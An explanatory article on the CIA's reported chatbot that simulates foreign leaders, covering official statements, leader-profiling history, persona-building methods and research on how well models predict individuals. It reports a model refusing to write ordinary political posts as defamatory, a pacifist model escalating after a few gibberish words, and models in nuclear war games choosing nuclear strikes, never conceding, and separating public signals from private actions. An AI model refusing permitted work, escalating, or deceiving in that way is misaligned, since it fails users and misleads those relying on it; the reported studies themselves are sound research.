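# The CIA's reported use of AI to simulate foreign leaders

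## What was reported and what the CIA has said

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump took office for the second time, the New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had spent two years developing a chatbot that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star also ran the full text as *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's first chief technology officer, praised the tool on the record. Very little about it has become public since.

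CIA analysts have been writing profiles of foreign leaders since long before chatbots existed. They use intelligence collected by spies and public information to assess a leader's background, beliefs and habits, and to anticipate what the leader will do. The Times presented the chatbot as a new aid to this work.

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text until it can continue a text or respond to one. A simulated leader is a large language model set up to answer questions as a particular leader would. A profile might tell an analyst that a certain president distrusts his generals, whereas an analyst can ask a simulated president about the generals, get a reply in the first person, object, and ask again. The Times did not explicitly say that the CIA's tool runs on a large language model, but it called the tool a chatbot "powered by artificial intelligence" and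 later mentioned that large language models power chatbots. The tool very likely does run on one, because it holds open-ended conversations and the CIA developed it between roughly early 2023 and early 2025.

### The report and the official who confirmed it

Only about four sentences of the Times article concern the tool. The rest is about how the CIA buys technology, which is important context for the one quotation. William Burns, the outgoing director, had ordered a review of the agency's technology. Dawn Meyerriecks, who led the review, told the Times that the CIA needed to start adapting commercial products after long believing it could do everything itself. Mulchandani's job was to make it easier for private companies to sell to the agency. He showed the reporter a six-foot chart of the approvals a contract requires.

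Mulchandani presented the leader chatbot as a success, calling it "a fantastic example of an app" that the CIA could "rapidly deploy and get out to production in a cheaper, faster fashion". His statement confirms that the app exists and is in production, meaning that its intended users work with it and it is not just a prototype. It also confirms that the agency considered the app quick and cheap to produce, though Mulchandani gave no figures for the time or cost.

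In a later speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that before he succeeded Burns, the CIA took up to 24 months on average to acquire a new piece of technology for the whole agency, and then at least nine more to assess its security. Two years from start to working tool is fast by that standard, although buying a product is different from developing one.

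Mulchandani is not quoted on whether the simulated leaders answer as the real ones would, or whether they have helped anyone foresee anything. The description of the tool, including the virtual presidents who answer back, is the reporter's paraphrase and is not attributed to a named official. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since the Times had spoken to several senior officials and the CIA evidently did not mind the story coming out.

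The CIA may well have wanted the chatbot to become public. Juliane Gallina, who led its directorate of digital innovation, told the Times that the more the agency shares about how it uses and buys technology, the more companies will want to work with it. A chatbot that impersonates presidents is a good example to show start-ups. If suppliers were the intended audience, that would explain why the only official comment is about speed and cost.

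### What later retellings added

Other outlets soon added details that the Times had not reported. Techno-Science's *With AI, the CIA creates doubles of foreign leaders*, which credits the Times, adds two. It speculates that the technology "could be applied" to Vladimir Putin of Russia or Kim Jong-un of North Korea. It also states as fact that the simulated leaders' answers are based on public data and intelligence collected by the agency. The Times had named those two sources for the profiles written by human analysts, not for the simulations, and Techno-Science seems to have applied them to both.

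OSINT Daily's blog post *Inside the CIA's Secret Chatbot* (2 February 2025) presented as fact what had been reported only as a possibility. Its author, Robert Morton, writes short stories about a CIA spymaster. He wrote that the chatbot learns from speeches, past decisions and tone of voice, takes in new intelligence in real time, and runs many simulations at once. He also wrote that analysts had used a simulated Putin to test American moves over Ukraine. Morton cited no sources, and one of his examples conflicts with the Times's account. He claimed that the CIA used the chatbot to anticipate the Taliban during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, but the withdrawal ended in August 2021, more than a year before the Times says development began.

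Morton also wrote that the tool ranks a leader's possible responses by likelihood. If true, this would be the most important of the added details, because it would mean the tool makes forecasts that someone could check against events, rather than only conversing in a leader's manner.

The story resurfaced as news in April 2026, when Modern.az's *Putin's "twin" created* (2026), a short item on an Azerbaijani site, reported that the CIA was working on "digital twins" of Putin and Chinese president Xi Jinping. Researchers use "digital twin" for a model of a particular person, built from that person's data and meant to answer as they would. The item gives no source, and no original report has surfaced in English or Russian. It describes a plan to build something that Mulchandani had called finished fifteen months earlier, so it may be the Times report retold several times.

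Three pages name Putin, but none of them adds any evidence, and his is the first name anyone would guess. If the CIA built such a tool, it would probably cover Russia and China, given the agency's job, but no one has reported that with a source.

### The tool among the CIA's other AI systems

CIA officials have been more forthcoming about the agency's other uses of AI. The best documented is Osiris, a system the CIA built for all 18 American intelligence agencies. Bajak (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, that thousands of analysts use it. Osiris works on unclassified public or commercially available material. It writes annotated summaries, and analysts can ask follow-up questions through a chatbot. Mulchandani said that Osiris uses several models from commercial providers, which he would not name. He also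 would not say whether the CIA was using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or video on demand) for anything major on classified networks.

In *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, an interview from the same week in May 2024, Bajak (2024) asked Mulchandani whether Osiris was the agency's only large-scale use of a large language model. "That's the only one we have disclosed publicly," Mulchandani replied. According to the Times's dates, the leader chatbot had by then been in development for more than a year.

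In the same interview, Mulchandani explained his widely quoted remark that people should treat generative AI like a "crazy, drunk friend". He meant it partly as a compliment. These systems sometimes hallucinate, or make things up, and he thought a wild suggestion could push a person out of a habitual way of thinking, much as a drunk friend at a bar might. Because they make things up, he would not yet use one to design an airplane. He warned that the systems can also be biased and narrowly focused, which he called the "rabbit hole" problem. He told Bajak that the human analyst "has primacy" and must be able to explain how he or she reached a conclusion. Mulchandani may have thought of the leader chatbot in the same way, valuing it for the ideas it provokes and not wanting anyone to rely on its answers, but this is a guess, because the one comment of his that the Times printed is about deployment.

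The closest thing to an early hint of the tool came from Linda Weissgold, who had retired in 2023 as the CIA's deputy director for analysis. She told Bajak that war-gaming would be a "killer app" for generative AI. A war game needs someone to play the other side. But she did not think any president would ever accept an intelligence judgement because "the black box just told me so".

Three months after the Times report, Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's head of AI, described what was running on the agency's top-secret systems. According to The Washington Times (2025), she told a summit at Vanderbilt University that generative AI was helping with summaries, search and "ideation", by which she meant helping analysts come up with ideas, including "counter-assumptions to their arguments". An analyst who believes that a foreign president is bluffing could use such a tool to work out what would have to be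 true if he were not. A simulated leader would be one way to do this, and Raman's phrase is probably the closest any official has come to describing the use without naming it. The newspaper's account of her talk does not mention simulated leaders.

By 2026 the emphasis had moved to drafting and to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* covered a speech that Michael Ellis, the deputy director, gave on 9 April 2026. Ellis said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into the analysts' software in the coming years to draft key judgements, edit for clarity and compare drafts with its tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. He expects officers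 to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. The leader chatbot could easily be one of the 300 projects, but Defense One did not report any comment from Ellis about it.

John Ratcliffe's speech of 30 June 2026 is the only case where the full prepared text is public, and it does not mention simulated leaders. Ratcliffe, the present director, said the CIA will "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go" because no approach to new technology is free of risk. He added that good intelligence will always need good judgement and that "only people can decide which path to follow". At a defence forum in California on 5 December 2026, he again argued that final decisions must stay with people, according to a Greek news report, Enikos' *CIA* (2026).

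Mulchandani's sentence of January 2025 still seems to be the only comment a named CIA official has made about the tool. Little can be inferred from the silence, because intelligence agencies rarely discuss their tools, and officials who speak for twenty minutes about AI in general have no need to mention one application. But without further comment, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency came to regard the chatbot as a success.

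### What is not public

At the news outlet GZERO, Nover, in *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?*, noted at the time that the CIA had given no details of the underlying technology, of any contractors, or of how it protects conversations that are probably classified. The full list of gaps is longer:

- **Which leaders.** The Times wrote of "foreign presidents and prime ministers" and named none. That wording fits Putin and Xi, and it fits most of the other heads of government in the world.
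- **Which model, and whose.** In 2024 Mulchandani told Bajak that the CIA was evaluating and using practically all the leading models, both commercial and open-source, and was not tying itself to any vendor. Microsoft had just begun to offer OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, but the product still needed accreditation for classified work. None of this identifies what the leader tool runs on, and the CIA may have changed the model several times since.
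- **What material goes in.** The simulated leaders may draw on public speeches alone, on the CIA's own leader profiles, or on raw reports from spies. The choice affects both what a simulated leader could know and how closely the agency would have to guard it.
- **Who uses it, and for what.** There is no figure for users. Nor is it clear whether the answers ever find their way into finished intelligence reports or only help analysts to think.
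- **Whether it is still running.** Ratcliffe said at his confirmation hearing that he would expand Burns's technology efforts. He has since turned the directorate that Gallina led into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. What this meant for the chatbot, if anything, is unknown.
- **How accurate it is.** The CIA has published no accuracy figure, and no official has said whether anyone at the agency compares the simulated leaders' answers with what the real leaders go on to do. Without such a comparison, even the analysts who use the tool every day could not know how far to trust it.

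## How a simulated leader can be built

The CIA has not published the design of its tool, so this section relies on methods that others have described openly. A simulated leader needs much of the same material as a leader profile, and both are hard to build because presidents do not give interviews to foreign analysts.

### Profiles written by analysts

During the Second World War, Walter Langer and his associates profiled Adolf Hitler for the Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's predecessor. VOA reports that the CIA began studying foreign leaders' health more rigorously in the late 1950s and early 1960s, partly to anticipate changes of government. The psychiatrist Jerrold Post later founded the agency's Center for the Analysis of Personality and Political Behavior. The center is best known for the profiles it wrote for the Camp David talks of September 1978, where President Jimmy Carter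 brokered an agreement between Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel.

Carter visited the CIA in August 1978 and asked to be "steeped in the personalities of Begin and Sadat". Stansfield Turner, the director, sent him brief profiles on 24 August with a one-page cover memo, *Personality Profiles of Sadat and Begin* (1978). *Personality Profiles in Support of the Camp David Summit* (Post, 1979) explains that the CIA could respond quickly because it had already done the research. Post's staff read classified reports, biographies and the press, and asked officers abroad to fill the gaps. Post thought the richest material came from debriefing officials who had dealt with the leader in person, because diplomatic reporting focused so heavily on current politics that astute observations about a leader's negotiating style were never written down.

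Few American officials knew Begin, so the analysts relied heavily on his two memoirs, and noticed that he had argued with his Russian jailers about details of the Soviet legal code. They also noticed that Sadat used the word "I" much more often after his visit to Jerusalem in November 1977, and connected this with what they called his "Nobel Prize complex", a growing preoccupation with his place in history. Their most useful conclusion about him was that he would make tactical concessions if someone persuaded him that he would achieve his overall goals.

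Carter said after the summit that he "wouldn't change a word", but his praise does not show that the work was accurate. Post acknowledged that such studies were as controversial in 1979 as in Langer's day. Tsao (2021) wrote in *Psychiatrists, Professors, Patriots*, an obituary in the CIA's journal, that the doubts remained among intelligence officers and policymakers.

The CIA's *President Carter and the Role of Intelligence in the Camp David Accords* (2013) reproduces a profile of each leader, and the July 1977 profile of Begin shows the difficulty of predicting a leader's decisions from his stated position. The analysts correctly reported that position, which was to oppose any return to the 1967 borders and leave open only minor concessions in the Sinai. Twenty months later he signed a treaty that returned all of the Sinai to Egypt. The analysts had also written that he believed face-to-face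 meetings could change leaders' approaches to seemingly intractable problems, and in hindsight this was probably the better clue to what he would do.

### Turning speeches into scores

Profiles of this kind depend on who writes them. Political scientists have tried to reduce that dependence by scoring a leader's public words according to fixed rules. One method, operational code analysis, goes back to Nathan Leites's studies of how the Bolsheviks negotiated. Alexander George later reorganised it into ten questions about a leader's beliefs, such as whether politics is basically a matter of harmony or conflict. Stephen Walker and his colleagues developed a way to answer these questions by coding the verbs in the leader's statements.

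*The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2018) applies the method to Putin and gives an example from an early interview: "We are using force against the bandits, not the people." The subject is "we", so the coder marks the speaker as acting. The verb describes a hostile deed and scores −3 on a scale from −3 for punishing to +3 for rewarding, with threatening and opposing among the steps in between. One of the final scores measures the leader's preferred strategy. It is the share of his own actions that are cooperative minus the share that are hostile. The quoted sentence alone gives −1, the lowest possible score. Four more sentences in which he supports or promises something would raise the score to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

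Software did this for 1,057,709 words that Putin spoke on foreign policy between becoming acting president and the end of 2016. His strategy score was 0.66, meaning he described about five in six of his own actions as cooperative. He scored 0.48 for how friendly he considered the political world, the same as the average of eleven mainstream leaders, while five "rogue" leaders averaged 0.15. He stood out for his hostility when speaking about terrorism and for how much control he believed he had over events.

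Leadership trait analysis, developed by the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, works similarly but scores personality. To score "conceptual complexity", for instance, the software compares how often a leader uses qualifying words such as "possibly" and categorical words such as "absolutely". The University at Albany's Leadership Analysis and Influence Operations Laboratory has a dataset of scores from both methods, and from three others, for more than 700 leaders.

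The scores are repeatable and allow comparison between leaders, but they don't measure whether a leader meant what he said. Albany's researchers are also working with a team at Xiamen University in China on a project called Digital Presidents, in which language models emulate presidents' speech and the researchers score the output with the same two methods. If a simulated president scores like the real one, the model has reproduced his verbal habits, which a speechwriter could also do.

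### From the record to an answer

To build a simulated leader, the builder first collects speeches, interviews, posts, memoirs and anything else in the leader's words, and perhaps documents about him. How much material is enough depends on the question. Nour, Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating U.S. Presidents for a Friendly Chat*, created 60 simulated American presidents from inaugural addresses and asked each what factors influence the economy. They checked the answers by having other language models guess which president had given each one. *Applying Generative AI to Study Political History*, a slide presentation of the work, shows the prompt, which opens by telling the model to forget any previous speech and treat the text in isolation. A model cannot really do that, because its training data included text about presidents such as Abraham Lincoln. When Lincoln's inaugural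 address doesn't address an economic question, the model will fill the gap from what it learned in training about Lincoln or about how presidents talk. The whole answer is fluent, so the user cannot tell which parts rest on the record.

The record can also mislead because speechwriters and press officers produce much of what leaders say. English translations lose implied meaning, so the Albany laboratory is developing coding software for Russian, Arabic and Chinese.

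The builder then writes a persona instruction, which tells the model whom to play. It can be a single sentence with a name or pages of biography. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) tested such instructions for members of the European Parliament. These are public figures who probably appeared in the models' training data, yet giving the models additional information about them still helped to steer the simulation. The models also leaned centre-left, both when predicting votes and when given counterfactual debates to test whether they would keep to the persona's position. A simulated nationalist may therefore be milder than the real one, because the model's own tendencies persist while it plays the role.

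The builder can then add retrieval, which means finding relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Usually a program converts each document into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and picks the documents closest to the question. This brings in facts the model never learned, including recent ones, and lets an analyst check the answer against the documents. However, because the program selects text for its similarity to the question, the text may be outdated or irrelevant, and in an unprecedented crisis there may be nothing relevant to find. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used a more elaborate version for Swiss lawmakers, linking each simulated lawmaker to a structured network of facts from that lawmaker's legislative record.

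A more laborious option is to train the model further on the leader's own words, which changes the model itself. This clearly improves imitation. *Point of Order* (2025) compared models that had only an instruction with models trained further on transcripts of real public meetings. The share of outputs that fooled a program trained to tell real text from generated text rose from 32.5% to 63.9%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model guesses each next word of the real transcript, fell from 14.37 to 6.64. The gains are less consistent on measures that go beyond resemblance. *ParliaBench* (2025) evaluated 27,560 generated parliamentary speeches and found statistically significant effects of further training in 45 of 70 comparisons, but two of the models improved in some respects and got worse in others. Further training also fixes the simulated leader at the date of the last document until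 someone trains the model again.

Then the analyst asks the question, and its wording and format can affect the answer. In the European Parliament study, models followed their personas better when they wrote an open answer before choosing from a list of options. Max Lamparth of Stanford told The Washington Times (2024) that a few words of gibberish could make a supposedly pacifist model escalate. An analyst is unlikely to type gibberish, but a model that sensitive may also react to differences in phrasing that the analyst hadn't considered.

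Finally, the same question is worth asking more than once. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a single answer may be a fluke, and twenty answers show what the model tends to produce. If 14 of 20 answers from a simulated president order an attack, the model tends to choose attack. That count can be read as a 70% chance of a real attack only if someone has checked that such counts match what real leaders go on to do.

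### The Congress study

Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined most of these steps in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* and published numerical results. Their dataset, which is updated daily, contains more than 3 million posts and reposts from the official Twitter (now X) accounts of members of Congress, going back to 2011. They used Llama 3 8B, a small model even when Meta released it in April 2024, without training it further.

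The researchers first tested whether generated posts could pass for real ones. For each of 100 randomly chosen members, they took 100 real posts from after 1 January 2023, gave the model the first 20 characters of each, and had it write the rest. They did this with three prompts. The first told the model only that it was a helpful assistant. The second gave it a one-line persona instruction with the member's name. The third added the member's older post that was most similar to the one being completed. They then tested whether a simple classifier could separate the 100 generated posts from 100 other real ones.

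Because any two batches of posts differ a little, the researchers also had the classifier try to separate two batches of real posts by the same member. This gave each member a floor, which is how detectable a perfect imitation would be. Each addition made the simulated posts harder to detect on average, and with the name and the old post, 16 of the 100 simulated members were at or below their own floor. The researchers also report that 63 were below the highest floor of any member. That is a much easier standard, because it compares everyone with the member whose real posts were easiest to tell apart. It is also the main support for their statement that the posts are "largely indistinguishable" from real ones.

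Two details of the set-up matter to anyone who wants to copy it. First, the search for an older post seems to have used the full text of the real post, including the part the model was supposed to write. This gave the model a hint that would not be available for a future statement. Second, the model sometimes refused to write a post on the grounds that the content was defamatory or harassing. The researchers removed these cases. The median number of removals was zero, but in the worst case it was 95 out of 100. Anyone simulating a belligerent president would have to deal with these refusals, because they would affect the statements that matter.

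In the second half of the study, the researchers predicted how members voted on 13 bills. For each bill, they had ChatGPT write 20 questions, such as whether the member supported the additional COVID-19 relief in the bill. Each simulated member answered every question 20 times in the form of a post, again with the help of a related older post. The researchers converted the answers into numbers and averaged them for each question. They then used the distances between members to draw a map on which members with similar answers are close together. They predicted each member's vote from the votes of the nearest members on the map.

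The median accuracy across the bills was 0.87. It was 0.62 when the researchers drew the map from the retrieved posts alone, so the model's answers clearly helped. For some bills, though, assuming that everyone votes with their party was more accurate. The researchers mention an earlier system, built on news articles and without simulated members, that averaged 0.9 on votes in earlier Congresses. They chose the best number of neighbours for each bill after seeing the results, which, as they say in a footnote, typically makes the accuracy look somewhat better than it is.

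More importantly, the method requires data on how most members voted on the same bill. The researchers hid a tenth of the votes at a time and predicted them from the rest. This is a fair test of whether the map carries information, but it doesn't test prediction before a vote. Some of the votes also took place before Meta trained the model. The American Rescue Plan Act, the researchers' worked example, passed in 2021, and the training data may well have included reports of who supported it.

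A "flip score" came closer to real forecasting. It was meant to show which senators might break with their party on a bill that the House had already passed. The score is 1 divided by the distance on the map between the senator and the nearest House member of the same party who broke ranks. A senator at distance 0.5 from such a member scores 2, and one at distance 4 scores 0.25. If no House member of the party broke ranks, the score is zero. Across four bills, senators with higher scores crossed party lines more often. But this forecast relies on several hundred real votes on the same question, and there are no comparable votes by similar leaders to help predict whether a foreign president will go to war.

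### Attempts to model Xi Jinping

In May 2024, The Washington Times reported that Stanford researchers wanted to build a model that could predict the Chinese government's moves in a war. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said they were still looking for data and hoped to collect large amounts of Chinese text. She did not know whether the model would represent Chinese military decision-making or just reflect what is accessible on the internet. Researchers can check simulations of members of Congress against thousands of recorded votes, but the Chinese leadership publishes nothing comparable about how it reaches its decisions, which makes this project harder.

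China has its own chatbot based on Xi Jinping. According to the Taipei Times (2024), its developers trained it on seven databases, one of which was "Xi Jinping Thought", the president's official doctrine, while most of the others concerned information technology. The chatbot should be good at reciting the doctrine, but nobody has presented it as a way to predict what Xi will do.

In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Stig Stenslie, research director at the Norwegian Intelligence School, proposes "Digital Beijingology," in which software would read far more Chinese official text than any person could and flag shifts in language or signs that someone is gaining or losing power. Human analysts would then interpret what it found. This approach treats official statements as evidence about the leadership, whereas a simulated Xi would produce more statements of the same kind.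 Stenslie proposes the method because leaders like Xi and Putin are hard intelligence targets. Outsiders have no access to the people who make decisions, and information leaks mainly when that serves the regime.

### Manner, public position and private decision

The methods above are best at reproducing how a leader sounds. They can also do well at predicting what he says in public, as long as his position is on record and he has not changed it. Governments most want to know what he decides in private, but a leader who is planning something has good reason to make his public statements a poor guide to his plans.

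Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Moscow had denied several times that it intended to do so, as Thiers recalls in *The psychology of war*. A simulated Putin built that January from the whole public record, and perfectly faithful to it, would have said no if asked whether Russia would invade. That answer could have been entirely in character, but an analyst who took it as a prediction would have been wrong.

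Two studies of Putin's speeches don't show whether the older scoring methods would have exposed the denials as false. Thiers compared his scores for 2000 to 2016 with two speeches from 21 and 23 February 2022, and found that his view of the world had become much more hostile and pessimistic. But by her own account, he dropped the pretence in those two speeches. A change that appears in the last days before an attack gives little warning, and because her comparison skips the five years in between, it cannot show when the change began. Dyson and Parent had similarly found that Putin's language about the West turned hostile after the 2014 intervention in Ukraine, with no spike before it. They concluded that he was an opportunist who justified himself after the fact, but he could also have kept his intentions to himself. His public speech cannot show which explanation is right, and they say that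 their results might need revising if private speech became available.

An analyst could ask the model what Putin was really thinking instead of asking it to imitate him. But the model would then have to rely on what other people had written about him, and only days before the invasion of Ukraine, some analysts were dismissing the idea of an attack because they thought Russia had too much to lose.

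Better evidence existed. The Biden administration was warning of an invasion, and Putin sent in more than 190,000 troops, according to *Russia's Gambit to Redefine the Current World Order*. None of that was in his speeches. Unlike a university, the CIA can give a model secret material, such as intercepted conversations, agents' reports and the kind of debriefings that Post valued most. With enough of it, a simulated leader might reflect what the real one tells his ministers rather than his televised remarks.

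This would probably narrow the gap but not close it. Secret material on the most guarded leaders is scarce, and a handful of reports would barely affect a model trained on a million words of public speech. Retrieval can give the model the one crucial report, but then the answer is only as good as that report, which may be wrong or planted. And if the CIA already has a reliable report that a president has ordered an attack, it does not need a simulation to find that out.

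Simulation would be most valuable when a leader has not yet decided what to do, because spies then have no decision to discover. An opportunist may not know what he will do until the occasion comes. During the peace talks with Israel, the CIA's analysts wrote that Sadat's own senior advisers were not always certain what he had in mind. A simulation would have to judge how a particular leader would respond to a specific offer, as Post's team tried to do for Camp David.

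## How well models predict a particular person

No accuracy test of the CIA's tool is public. Researchers elsewhere have tested language models on ordinary people, on elected politicians and in invented crises, and their results give a rough idea of what such a tool could do. These results are easy to misread, though, because a simulation can predict a leader correctly most of the time without giving an analyst any new information.

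### What a prediction has to beat

Suppose a president has faced ten comparable provocations and retaliated after eight of them. An analyst describes each case to a simulated version of him, and it answers "I will retaliate" every time, which is right in eight cases out of ten. But a forecaster who knew only how often he retaliates could give a more accurate probability by saying "80%" each time.

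The Brier score shows why. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if he retaliated, 0 if he didn't), so lower is better. "I will retaliate" counts as 100%, so the simulated leader has an error of 0 in eight cases and 1 in two, and scores 2/10 = 0.20. The forecaster is off by 0.2 in eight cases and 0.8 in two, and scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16.

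The 80% is the base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. To beat it, a simulation has to identify when the president will hold back. One that gave 90% in the eight cases where he retaliated and 30% in the two exceptions would score 0.026. Asking the same question 20 times doesn't by itself improve on the base rate. If 16 of the 20 answers are "retaliate" whatever the provocation, the simulation has only reproduced it.

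The example overstates how well a forecaster would do, because the 80% comes from the same ten cases being forecast. A real forecaster would have to estimate that figure from earlier cases and decide which of them are comparable. Few leaders make even ten comparable decisions, and with only ten cases, one lucky guess raises accuracy by ten percentage points. A fair test would probably have to pool cases from many leaders.

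### Ordinary people

Researchers can get enough cases when they study ordinary people. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) studied Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, economic preferences, reasoning and background. The researchers made a digital twin of each person by putting that person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into a model's prompt. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and asked the twins the same questions. This gave them 164 outcomes to compare, from 1,784 people.

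The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answers and their AI twin's, divided by the range of the answer scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. The researchers also calculated the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether people who score higher than others have twins who also score higher.

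| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model told 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model given the 500-odd answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.75 is a modest improvement on the 0.63 that random answers get. Using the full set of answers instead of 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.002, which is not statistically significant. The correlation did improve, so the extra detail carried some information about the individual, but 0.2 is weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also found that the twins stereotyped people and were more rational than their human counterparts. The greater rationality would be a problem in simulating any leader who acts out of pride or anger.

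Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got much better results in *Synthetic Personalities*. They built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 held-back questions. Their best accuracy was 78.8%, with the model Gemma 4, and their best correlation was 0.590, with Qwen 3. Part of the difference is probably that the held-back questions came from the same survey as the material in the prompt, and someone's answers about their job and household are good predictors of their other answers in that survey. Peng and colleagues used new studies on a wide range of subjects. For a leader, the German test is more like asking about a topic he has already discussed many times, while the American one is more like asking about a new crisis.

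Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe an earlier project that built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the twins matched people's answers 83% as well as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again two weeks later. Twins built from demographics alone scored 74%. In economic games, where people make choices instead of stating opinions, the interview twins scored 66%.

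Foreign analysts usually have to rely on a leader's public statements. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that situation by testing predictions based on people's Facebook posts. The researchers gave the posts to GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral and had each model complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. They compared the results with the person's real scores, the model's answers without the posts, and values drawn from the general population. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and more text did not reliably reduce the error.

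The models did best on people near the middle of each trait. A low average error can therefore be misleading, because most people are near the middle, and a model that gives everyone a middling score will have a small average error even if it has learned nothing about anyone. For people with very high or very low scores, the models' predictions often stayed close to the middle, or were good at one end of the scale and bad at the other. Heads of government are probably unusual in several ways, and a simulation that pulls them towards the average would be wrong about the traits that set them apart.

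Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models a person's actual trait scores without any posts. GPT-4 most clearly turned these into consistent answers, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Some of the difficulty therefore seems to come from inferring personality from text, and an expert's profile of a leader might supply what the model misses. In the German study, however, all three models were more accurate with a person's raw answers than with a written summary when they had the full record. It is still unclear which kind of material would improve a simulation of a leader more.

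### Members of the European Parliament

The people in these studies were unknown to the models, whereas any large model's training data includes a great deal about famous politicians. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* is therefore a closer test. It covers 27,770 votes that 710 members cast on 47 proposals in 2024. The researchers used two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Each prompt identified the member, including their country, national party and European group, provided speeches from the debate with the names removed, and asked for a vote. Llama's training data ended before the first of these votes, so it could not have included the results. The Congress study may not have ruled out that problem.

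The larger Llama had the best weighted F1 score, 0.793. For each kind of vote, this measure combines the share of the model's predictions that were correct with the share of real votes it found, and it gives common kinds more weight. About 77% of the real votes were in favour, so always predicting a vote in favour would score 0.666. The model clearly beat that baseline, but the member's national party was the strongest predictor. When the researchers replaced the short list of attributes with a summary of the member's Wikipedia article, the larger Llama did slightly worse, at 0.779. It seems to have relied mostly on how a party's members usually vote, which is a poor guide to a president or prime minister, who often decides the party line.

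Abstentions made up 6% of the votes, and the best model almost never predicted one. Politicians often abstain for strategic reasons, much as a head of government may put off a decision or avoid taking sides. A tool that tends to predict a yes or a no would miss such choices.

The models' votes also leaned centre-left. Without a persona, the larger Llama and the larger Qwen each supported 43 of the 47 proposals, which most closely matched the records of the centre-left and liberal groups. With personas, the models predicted centre-left, liberal and green members best and members of groups at the edges of the political spectrum worst. Politics may not explain all of the yes votes, since about two thirds of the speeches were favourable. When the researchers replaced the speeches with ones that argued the opposite, the larger Llama without a persona supported only 32 proposals, although Qwen's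 votes did not change. Both model families date from 2024, and current models may lean less or differently.

### The model behind the role

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (*ANIMASK*, 2026) measured how much of a simulated character's behaviour comes from the persona and how much from the model. They stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Plus. At each important decision, they also ran the model with the character's personality removed, leaving only the name, location and factual memories. They calibrated another language model against their own judgements and used it to rate how forceful each action was, on a five-step scale from yielding to crossing a line by force, threat or deception.

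In about three quarters of the decisions, the model chose something that suited the character even without being given the personality. The persona demonstrably changed the level of force in only 7% of decisions with Gemini and 16% to 18% with the other models. When a character's personality called for crossing a line, the models chose something milder one time in five. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas the human authors resolved the central tension in 39 of the 40 stories. The endings alone are weak evidence, because authors have to finish their plots and presidents often let a dispute drag on. The comparison with and without a persona is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how the author ended the story.

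Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the characters during the stories. One woman's persona put her own supremacy above any moral restraint, and she affirmed this perfectly in every interview. But when the situation called for force, she backed down, as the model did without her persona. Across all the characters, good interview scores were not associated with a larger effect of the persona on decisions. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) had approached the same problem by asking a model to forecast its own moves in a game about trusting another player with money, and Zhang and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model's stated beliefs do not govern what it does in a role. An analyst who questions a simulated president about his beliefs and gets all the right answers has therefore tested how well the model imitates him, but still knows little about how well it predicts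 his decisions.

Models also show tendencies other than caution when they play leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, the model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

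Each model had its own style. Claude won all six of its games against the other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one, because it became far more willing to escalate as time ran out. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with. There were also only 21 games. Still, if the CIA changed the model it used to simulate a president, the simulated president's appetite for risk might change too, even though the real president had done nothing different.

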